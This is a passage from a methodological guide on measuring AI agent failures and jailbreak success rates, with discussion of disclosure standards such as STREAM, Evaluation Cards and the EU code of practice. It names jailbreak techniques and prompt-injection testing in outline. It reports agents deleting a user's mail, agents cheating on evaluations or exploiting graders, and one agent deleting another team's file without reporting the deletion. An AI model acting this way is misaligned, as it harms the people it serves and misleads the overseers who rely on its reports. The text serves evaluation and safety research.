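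Early stopping saves the most by skipping late turns, where some failures occur. In the earlier example, ending a 60-turn rollout at turn 40 saves 55% of the input tokens, but the tester can't see what the agent would have done in the last 20 turns. Yue's agent deleted her mail only after compaction, and the newer Petri seeds are designed to introduce opportunities for bad behavior later in the conversation. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed a long simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

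A predictor trained on older agents may also be wrong about new behavior. If a new agent's failure begins with steps that always ended safely in the past, the predictor will probably predict a safe outcome with high confidence. Shi and colleagues say EarlyEval needs a stable benchmark with many completed runs. They recommend using EarlyEval to compare versions during development and full runs for published scores. Petri's auditor invents new situations in each audit, so old runs are less useful for predicting outcomes there.

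Stopping a run is much safer after a failure has happened. Once the office agent has deleted the mail, the tester has proof that the failure can occur and can end the run, unless the test also measures how much damage follows.

A tester could let a random fifth of the runs that the predictor marks as safe continue. If the predictor marks 400 runs as safe, 80 of them continue. If 2 of those 80 fail, about 10 of the 400 would have failed if all had continued. If none fails, the failure rate among the 400 could still be up to 3.75% under the 3/*n* rule, so this check can catch a bad predictor but can't rule out rare failures.

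### Dividing a fixed budget

Running more seeds usually improves an estimate of the average failure rate more than repeating the same seeds does. Suppose a tester can run 100 rollouts, and 30% of possible seeds always produce the failure while the others never do. One rollout from each of 100 seeds gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Five rollouts from each of 20 seeds give 10.2 points, because the repeats add no information. If every seed instead produced the failure 30% of the time, both plans would give 4.6 points. Testers still need repeats to measure how often a particular seed leads to failure, and repeats save the work of writing and checking new seeds.

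The choice between one long run and several shorter ones is less clear. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with coding agents on problems where a program can score every attempted solution. The study used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Independent attempts provide a baseline. If one agent makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the odds favor the first agent by ten to one. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points whenever the budget grows tenfold. Within a single session, agents often improved faster than the baseline at first, then more slowly. Liu and colleagues recommend ending a session when it falls permanently behind the baseline and starting a new one.

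For the model Kimi K2.7 on a packing puzzle, that point came at 38 million tokens. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 89%. Three was the best of the six divisions tested, but the published formula rounds 100/38 down to two sessions. The result is good evidence for splitting a large budget, but weaker evidence that the formula can predict the best split.

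These agents were trying to solve problems, not find failures in another model, but auditors may slow down for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long session gets stuck with its early choices, much as Anthropic's first auditing agent fixated on early guesses. Running many copies of that agent in parallel worked better but used more computing power.

Splitting the budget fails if each attempt is too short. On the robot tasks in *SEAR* (2026), some models lost 5 to 24 points when three short attempts replaced one long session, because each attempt ended before the model would normally have first succeeded. If the office agent needs 40 turns to reach compaction, three 20-turn rollouts won't show what it does afterward. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the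 agent's changes to its environment persist, as they do in a mailbox.

The value of longer runs also varies by task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on a set of hard mathematics problems. On a set of coding tasks, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

Long runs leave less money for repeats. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran most of their main comparisons only once because a single run could cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. But shorter runs would have misled them, because on all four software engineering tasks their system trailed the best alternative after a quarter of the budget and led at the end.

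To choose a length, a tester can do a few long runs and then calculate the cost per failure found at each possible stopping point. The security company Irregular proposed a similar measure for hacking tasks, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. According to AISI, this cost fell as the budget grew, then rose when the extra tokens mostly went to hopeless attempts. Stopping where the cost per failure is lowest favors failures that appear early, so a tester worried about late ones should keep some runs going past that point.

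Branching is most useful when a risky situation takes a long time to set up. If the setup takes 50 turns of a 60-turn rollout, replaying the last ten uses about 30% of the target's input tokens for a full rerun. A tester who saves the conversation and the state of the mailbox at turn 50, then starts a fresh auditor there, can get about three new endings with the input tokens needed for one new rollout. Because these endings all share the same first 50 turns, the tester can't use them to estimate how often a session would get that far.

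## When two attack success rates can be compared

Testers often compare a new model with an old one, or one attack with another, and their usual evidence is a pair of attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are unsound, and they use a medical trial to explain why.

Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe only the people in the trial, so doctors have to generalize from them to predict that future patients will also do better. To call the treatment superior, they also have to decide how much survival matters compared with side effects or cost. If the trial had measured survival after two years on the new treatment but after three years on the standard one, the two rates would not be comparable.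 Published comparisons of attacks often have a similar flaw.

### What a success rate estimates

An *estimand* is the quantity in the wider world that a tester wants to know, and the measured rate is an estimate of it. In the trial, the estimand is the three-year survival rate among all patients who might receive the treatment. For an attack, it is a probability of success, which means little until the tester describes the situation. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

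- *The success criterion* defines which responses count as failures of the target. It is the verdict of an ideal expert, and a real judge only approximates it.
- *The distribution of goals* describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The goals in a test are a sample from this distribution.
- *The conditions* cover the attacker's access, information and resources.

For the office agent, a success might be any deletion that the user did not approve. The goals might be the kinds of mail a dishonest supplier would want to remove, and the conditions might allow five emails but no view of the agent's tool calls. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts into one result per goal, because an attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

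Two attack success rates can support a claim about safety if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, would answer the safety question. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately reflects its estimand. More rollouts can't fix a failure of either requirement, because they only reduce random error. These requirements don't apply to testers who just want to find an interaction that demonstrates a failure, since they aren't comparing rates.

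### One attempt or many

The rule for combining attempts can determine which system looks safer. Suppose system A fails on 5% of attempts at every prompt, while system B always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. System C fails on 1% of attempts at every prompt. The table shows the share of prompts on which each system fails at least once.

| Attempts per prompt | System A | System B | System C |
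|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 63% |

A and B have the same attack success rate on one attempt, but 20 attempts break 64% of A's prompts (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) and still only 5% of B's. C's rate is a fifth of B's on one attempt but much higher than B's on 20. Both measures are legitimate, but the single-attempt rate describes what happens when someone asks once, while the best-of-20 rate describes an attacker who can easily keep trying.

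Real systems seem to combine features of A and B. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST tried to make an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would almost never have failed, so in some cases nearly every attempt must have failed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) similarly reports that some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts.

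The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One randomly alters letters in the request, and the other, ADV-LLM, is a trained attacker. ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on about 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

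Feng and colleagues also predict such figures from smaller tests. If a share *R<sub>n</sub>* of requests has not succeeded after *n* attempts, the share left after *N* attempts is about

*R<sub>N</sub>* = *R<sub>n</sub>* · (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>

Here α depends on how the success rate varies between requests. If 40% of requests have not yet succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will remain after 1,000. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, the average error was 1.7 percentage points. But the formula assumes that every request eventually succeeds, so it would fail for a system like B. *Depth, Not Breadth* adds a group of requests that never succeed, but the formula still fits its data poorly.

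### Published comparisons with mismatched counts

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison between two ways of getting Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a reported success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds an optimized string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation drew eight answers per request under each of 49 settings and used the most harmful-looking of the 392, while GCG got one answer per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the different strings it produced during its 500 optimization steps.

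To see how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers per request under each setting. The chance that a single answer was judged harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. The average therefore barely changed, but repeated attempts could now succeed on those other requests. On the smaller 7B version, the single-answer rate rose more clearly, so the settings did have some effect of their own.

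Their other main example is a study by Chu and colleagues of 17 attack methods on eight models. Each method got about 50 attempts per goal, but the baseline, the unmodified request, got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as harmful. In the original study, the best attack scored 88% on this model and most scored below 60%. Sophisticated attacks may therefore do little better than repeating the unmodified request.

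However, the 83% probably exaggerates how well asking again works. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same model 50 unmodified requests 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. According to a classifier from the developers of Generation Exploitation, who also supplied Chouldechova and colleagues' judge, 80% of the requests succeeded. The figure was 50% with a stricter judge and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Some answers were incoherent text containing words from the request, and a temperature of 2.0 would probably produce more of these. Chu and colleagues' baseline was still too weak, but this evidence doesn't show that a stronger one would have matched the best attack.

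Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. Against Vicuna 7B, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 goals, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. DeepInception, which puts the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% with one answer per goal. When both were limited to five answers per goal, the rewriting method succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. The rewriting method also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

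Even a single attack can have several success rates, depending on its configuration. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR attack on Mistral 7B in nine configurations. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of prompts, and the average was 40%. 88% of prompts were broken by at least one configuration. They conclude that different configurations break different prompts. But using several configurations also means more attempts at each prompt, and they didn't compare this with repeating the best one, so the extra attempts could account for much of the gain over 69%.

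### When the judge or the goals distort a comparison

If a judge makes different mistakes on different systems, two equally safe systems can get different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = *t* · α + *f* · (1 − α)

where α is now the true failure rate, *t* is the share of failures that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if *t* and *f* are 0.76 and 0.16 for one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the distortion, since (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough, so testers should check it separately for each target and attack.

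Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%. The type of attack can matter as much as the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a stricter judge evaluated the answers. In 31 of 50 responses, Vicuna had just translated the request back into English.

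The goals can be invalid too. Chu and colleagues' list of harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe. One topic may also have a higher success rate than another only because its requests are milder.

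### What counts as one observation

In an adaptive search, each attempt depends on earlier ones, so the formula for repeated attempts does not apply. Many searches also stop at the first success, which can distort the success rate per attempt. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts always make the target fail and the other 50 never do, and the search tries each prompt until it succeeds or reaches 20 attempts. It will record 50 successes in 1,050 attempts, a rate of 4.8%. With a limit of 10 attempts, the rate would be 9.1% (50 of 550). The target is the same in both cases, and trying each prompt once would give a rate of 50%.

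Continuing a conversation after an attack succeeds causes other errors. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) measured how often successful conversations under several multi-turn attacks ended with a reply that no longer counted as harmful. The rate ranged from 4% to 38%, depending on the attack, the requests and the judge, so scoring only the last reply could change which attack looks best. Turns after a success also aren't new evidence of failure. In *PsychJail* (2026), the attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on the first turn for 67% of prompts and by the third for 80%, so most later turns came after the model had already failed.

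One observation should therefore be a complete search from one seed, including all its attempts and branches. The result is whether the search found a failure and how much of the budget it had used by then. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) analyzes such results with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It plots the share of goals achieved by each point in the budget, and goals that were never achieved stay in the data as "no success so far". A tester who plots this curve for each target can compare the targets at any budget and see whether their order changes.

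If an attacker learns from one seed and applies the lesson to the next, the seeds aren't independent, and the whole training run counts as one observation. DialTree's results, for example, varied between training runs, and adding more test goals would not reveal this.

A tester who wants to use the result of every branch needs *clustered* standard errors, which account for the similarity of results from the same seed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. If every seed has *m* branches and the correlation between two branches of the same seed is ρ, it is approximately

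clustered error = ordinary error × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose 20 seeds with ten branches each produce 60 failures, a rate of 30%. Treating the 200 branches as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 24 to 36%. If the correlation between branches from the same seed (ρ) is 0.5, the standard error is 7.6 points and the interval is about 15 to 45%. In one reading test that Miller examined, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one. If several seeds are variations on one scenario, the tester should cluster by scenario.

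When two targets face the same seeds, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each seed. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference, because it removes much of the variation between easy and hard seeds. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates both clustered and paired intervals.

The interval also depends on whether the claim is about a model's performance on a fixed set of questions or on all similar questions, a distinction made in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The second estimate is more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have given a different result. A clear difference between two models on one set of seeds may therefore not be good evidence of a difference on similar seeds.

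### The same trajectories or the same search

A tester can compare targets more fairly by giving them all the same saved trajectories, or by running the same search procedure on each with the same budget.

Replaying saved trajectories tests how targets respond to the same inputs. It takes little compute, and the auditor's choices can't differ between targets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly uses standard prompts and shared judges for all systems. But in a replayed conversation, the user's later messages respond to what another model said. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents keep track of a user's situation, shows that replaying another model's conversations can substantially raise or lower scores. Williams and colleagues limit this problem in their replay of ChatGPT conversations by having the new model write only the next reply, but this can't show where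 the new model would have taken the conversation.

Saved trajectories are also biased if the tester keeps only successful attacks. In *PsychJail*, conversations that had each broken Llama 3.1 8B at least once broke other models 61% of the time. Using those conversations to compare Llama with the other models would probably make Llama look worst even if all were equally safe.

Old attacks can also make a new model look too safe. In NIST's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed attacks for that model on some tasks and tested them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that fixed attacks rarely beat. But the fixed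 attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the increase.

Running the same search on every target measures how easily one searcher can break each target within its budget. This is closer to what a real attacker does, but the searcher may suit one target better than another. In the auditor-context experiment, DeepSeek looked much more prone to reward hacking when Grok was the auditor than when GPT-5.6 was. A target that was trained against the searcher, as GPT-5.6 was against GPT-Red, has an even clearer advantage. Equal budgets are also hard to define, since two searches with the same number of turns can use very different numbers of tokens.

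Saved trajectories are better for checking whether an update fixed known failures, while a new search is better for estimating how well a target resists an adaptive attacker. A tester can combine them by searching each target with several auditors, then replaying every trajectory on every target. The tester should report each target's results on trajectories found against it separately from its results on trajectories found against the others. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even results from identical tests may not be comparable if a developer has trained the newer model on the test questions.

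### Can rough comparisons still rank systems?

A tester may need only the right order of systems, not their exact rates, and some evidence suggests that the order is fairly stable. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranks six models using 12 versions of the judge's instructions. On average, two versions put about 94% of model pairs in the same order (a Kendall's τ of 0.89). The safest and least safe models kept their places, and nearly all the changes were among the middle four. Rankings also stayed similar in *SSP-Bench* (2026) after its developers rebuilt the benchmark with stronger models (τ = 0.93).

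Both of these tests changed one part of the evaluation and kept the rest. Rankings agree much less when the evaluations differ more. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks and finds that they agreed no better than random rankings would (Kendall's *W* of 0.10). Llama 4 Maverick had the highest attack success rate on a prompt-injection benchmark but one of the lowest rates of misaligned behavior on another. The benchmarks measure different things, so they could all be accurate, but none of them measures safety in general. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also reports that rankings changed when it added jailbreaks to ordinary harmful prompts. Llama models that had looked robust did far worse, while Claude models still did well.

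Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison is meaningful only if the estimands are comparable, but that seems too strict when the mismatch favors the method that scored lower. DialTree's trained attacker beat two methods that sent many more messages per goal, so extra attempts can't explain its lead, although it did have the benefit of training. Generation Exploitation's lead over GCG is much weaker evidence because the mismatch favored Generation Exploitation.

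## STREAM and Evaluation Cards: what a published result should disclose

Readers can judge whether two success rates are comparable only if the testers disclose how many attempts they made, which model versions they used and how often the judge was wrong. Reports on new AI models often omit such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what these reports should contain. The eight researchers include staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. They based STREAM on an earlier checklist and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

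STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues started with these weapons because security experts have studied them closely and seem to agree more about which AI capabilities would be dangerous here than in many other fields. They think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as hacking, but warn that the current version doesn't cover everything a report on red-teaming needs.

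### How STREAM scores a report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is about, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to do its best, the results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. For example, a report that gives a score with a 95% confidence interval gets half a point for uncertainty, and the full point if it also gives the number of runs. Some criteria are alternatives, so a report on a test with an AI grader and a human comparison has to meet only 23 of the 28.

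STREAM gives a developer credit only for information in the report itself, not for details found only in the benchmark's original paper. It grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test, though readers would at least be able to see the test's flaws.

### What carries over to a search

Most of STREAM's criteria have an equivalent in a search, but a search has more parts to describe.

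| STREAM criterion | Equivalent in a search | What readers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test items | Number of seeds | Rollouts and branches per seed |
| Version and safeguards of the tested model | The same details for the target | The auditor's version, instructions and extra material |
| Limits on the tested model's time or tokens | The target's limits | The auditor's limits and the stopping rule |
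| Grading method and its agreement with other graders | The same details for the judge | Whether the judge also guided the search |
| Average or maximum score, uncertainty, number of runs | Success rate with the same details | The number of attempts allowed per goal |
| One example, with a note on how typical it is | One trajectory | How the tester chose it and whether anyone can replay it |

STREAM has no criterion for coverage or for searches that found nothing. Benchmarks hardly need such criteria, because the list of questions defines what is covered and every wrong answer lowers the score. In a search, however, a tester can leave out a seed that found nothing, and readers won't know it was tried.

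Two of STREAM's other criteria may matter even more for a search than for a benchmark. The first is that testers state which results would count as evidence of danger or safety, and whether they decided this before the test. Testers who haven't decided in advance can search until something odd turns up and then call it a failure. The second is that they report results under alternative conditions, or say that they tried none. The auditor-context experiment showed how much such conditions can change a score.

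### How often the settings are missing

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this information reaches the public. Its system, introduced in June 2026, gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Each card traces a score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The card also flags missing settings and thin documentation, and shows who reported the score and whether it is comparable with others. Unlike STREAM, it doesn't grade the report.

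Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the cards cover only two such settings, temperature and maximum answer length. For agents, they also cover the testing software, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. Every agent result in the collection lacked both the plan and the limits, and the limits are the closest thing on a card to a search budget.

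Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers disclosed an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outsiders.

These figures probably overstate how much testers keep secret. If a developer gives the temperature in a PDF but it never reaches the collection, the card lists it as missing. If a field is empty for every agent, the leaderboards that supplied the data may not have had a place for it. Some settings no longer exist, such as the temperature on Anthropic's newest interface. But whatever the reason for a gap, someone who relies on a leaderboard can't repeat the test.

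Few results have an independent check. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Several organizations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (52%) their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues chose. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs.

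### A proposal for NeurIPS

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed making disclosure a condition of publication at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rule would apply when a paper argues that an advanced model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. It would not apply to a bare benchmark score. Authors would list each such claim and choose a level of disclosure for it:

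| Level | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

Authors would also have to state which version they tested, in what environment, and what remains uncertain. The proposal includes an invented paper on an evaluation that used 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its authors admit they didn't estimate the judge's error rate or control for evaluation awareness. A reader who knows this would put much less weight on the paper's claim that the model is below the danger threshold.

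The proposal would not affect most company safety claims, because they appear in the companies' own reports, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies want the credibility of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but a company can release a model without publishing a research paper. The confidential panel would also take at most five papers per conference at first. The five questions proposed for the authors' checklist cover prompts, judges, versions and confidence intervals, but not failed searches.

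### What regulators require

Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to large-scale risks and to describe how they ran and scored the tests.

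The code requires companies to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and these can be whole trajectories. Random sampling keeps a company from choosing only flattering examples, but it will usually miss a rare failure. If 1 in 100 rollouts fails, five random ones will include no failures about 95% of the time (0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.95). The code therefore also requires companies to include any trajectory that matters for understanding a risk.

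The code is less specific about budgets and failed searches. Companies have to describe the resources their evaluation teams had, but a team's total computing power doesn't show how much each search was allowed to use. A search that found nothing belongs in the report if it is relevant to a risk, but the report has no separate entry for such searches. Companies send all of this to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

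Without transcripts, readers can't tell real successes from runs in which the agent cheated. CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST, used a language model to search the logs of its own agent evaluations and found cases in which agents had obtained the solutions or exploited the way a task was graded. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

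### What METR saw that the public did not

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low. It gave METR an internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as a best guess. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

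The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

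METR had much more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

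This lets readers see roughly how much they have to take on trust, though they can't check the conclusions themselves. For example, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A report that withholds little can deal with this in one sentence. METR, for example, stated that it had noted every removal that was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies.

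### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, on December 1, 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

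The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is too close to Astra's to rank the two with any confidence.

Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With only one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. The rates of 1.1% and 4.1% are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably had several variants.

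The average also doesn't show whether an agent always cheats in one scenario or occasionally cheats in all of them. A developer could fix the first problem by finding out what is special about that scenario. The second would be harder to fix and more likely to appear in other tasks.

Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to break anonymous models, show how to report a large search. In the one held in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Gray Swan states that an attempt is one user message, which makes the denominator clear. It also reports that only 1,179 participants broke a model. A list of successful attacks would not have shown that about three quarters of these human searches found nothing.

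### Leaked attacks and spoiled tests

Publishing everything creates two problems. A witness for a prompt injection can be used as a working attack until the developer fixes the weakness. Published seeds can also end up in a model's training data, which spoils the test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason.

However, most of the information readers need creates neither problem. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a search was limited to 60 turns, stopped at the first success or found no failure for 28 of 40 seeds. Coverage is harder to disclose safely, since attackers could start from a list of the techniques that work against a model. A tester could publish the number of techniques that worked and name them only to reviewers.

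Secrecy can also be temporary. Software security researchers often tell the developer about a weakness first and publish the details after a fix. Testers can do the same with witnesses, and can release old seeds when new ones replace them. They can also publish the instructions for generating tests instead of the tests themselves, as Bloom's users do when they share a seed.

The usual compromise for material that has to stay private is tiered access. The public gets the settings, counts and conclusions, while independent reviewers also get the seeds and full trajectories. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend a similar split, with full reports for company boards and sometimes regulators, and shortened ones for everyone else. They also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after the model changes. Under STREAM,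 a developer loses no points for withholding sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report.

Tiered access works only if the reviewers can tell the public when the withheld material matters. METR's October review was useful because it did that, but Anthropic could have blocked the disclosure. A tester that grants access should therefore give up the right to veto that one disclosure, even if it keeps the right to remove the details. The reviewers should also be independent, which is difficult because few people have the expertise and many of them have worked with the companies they review.

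### A one-page record

The record below describes an invented evaluation of the office agent. Each seed is one goal, and each search allows up to five attempts at it. The auditor's memory of earlier attempts is cleared between searches. The last column shows whether each item comes from a published standard or proposal, or is inferred from the evidence on search-based tests.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
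|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent delete mail without approval? | STREAM |
| Target | Office Agent 2.3 with Model T (October 14, 2026), temperature 1.0, normal safeguards, compaction after 100,000 tokens | STREAM |
| Auditor | Model A (October 2, 2026), instructions attached, no extra material | Inferred |
| Tool | Audit Tool 1.6, rollback off, realism check on | Inferred |
| Seeds | 40, with eight for each of five situations | STREAM |
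| Budget | Five attempts per search, 60 turns per attempt | STREAM for the target's limits; inferred for the search |
| Stopping rule | First confirmed deletion or end of budget, fixed in advance | Inferred |
| Repeats | Three searches per seed, 120 in total | STREAM |
| Judge | A program compares the mailbox before and after, and Model J checks for approval. People confirmed all 24 failures and found no missed ones in 60 random attempts marked safe | STREAM |
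| Rate on the first attempt | 12 of 120 searches, 10% (95% interval 2 to 18%, clustered by seed) | STREAM for the interval; inferred for the choice of rate |
| Rate within five attempts | 24 of 120 searches, 20% (9 to 31%, clustered by seed) | As above |
| Rate per goal, after three searches | 12 of 40 seeds, 30% (18 to 45%) | As above |
| Coverage | Failures after compaction (7 of 8 seeds), server errors (4 of 8) and vague requests (1 of 8). None with planted instructions or urgent deadlines. Not tried: shared mailboxes, languages other than English | Inferred |
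| Null results | No failure in 96 of 120 searches, or in any search for 28 of 40 seeds | Inferred |
| Lost runs | Provider errors interrupted four searches, which the testers reran in full | Inferred |
| Cost | $1,600 in model fees for 534 attempts, plus 21 hours of reading | Inferred |
| Witnesses | 24 saved, of which three are public, one for each situation with failures | STREAM for one example; EU code for trajectories that matter |
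| Withheld | Seeds and 21 witnesses. An outside reviewer saw them all and reports that they don't change the conclusions | STREAM and the NeurIPS proposal |
| Scope | Simulated user and mail server. The rates do not estimate failures in ordinary use | NeurIPS proposal |

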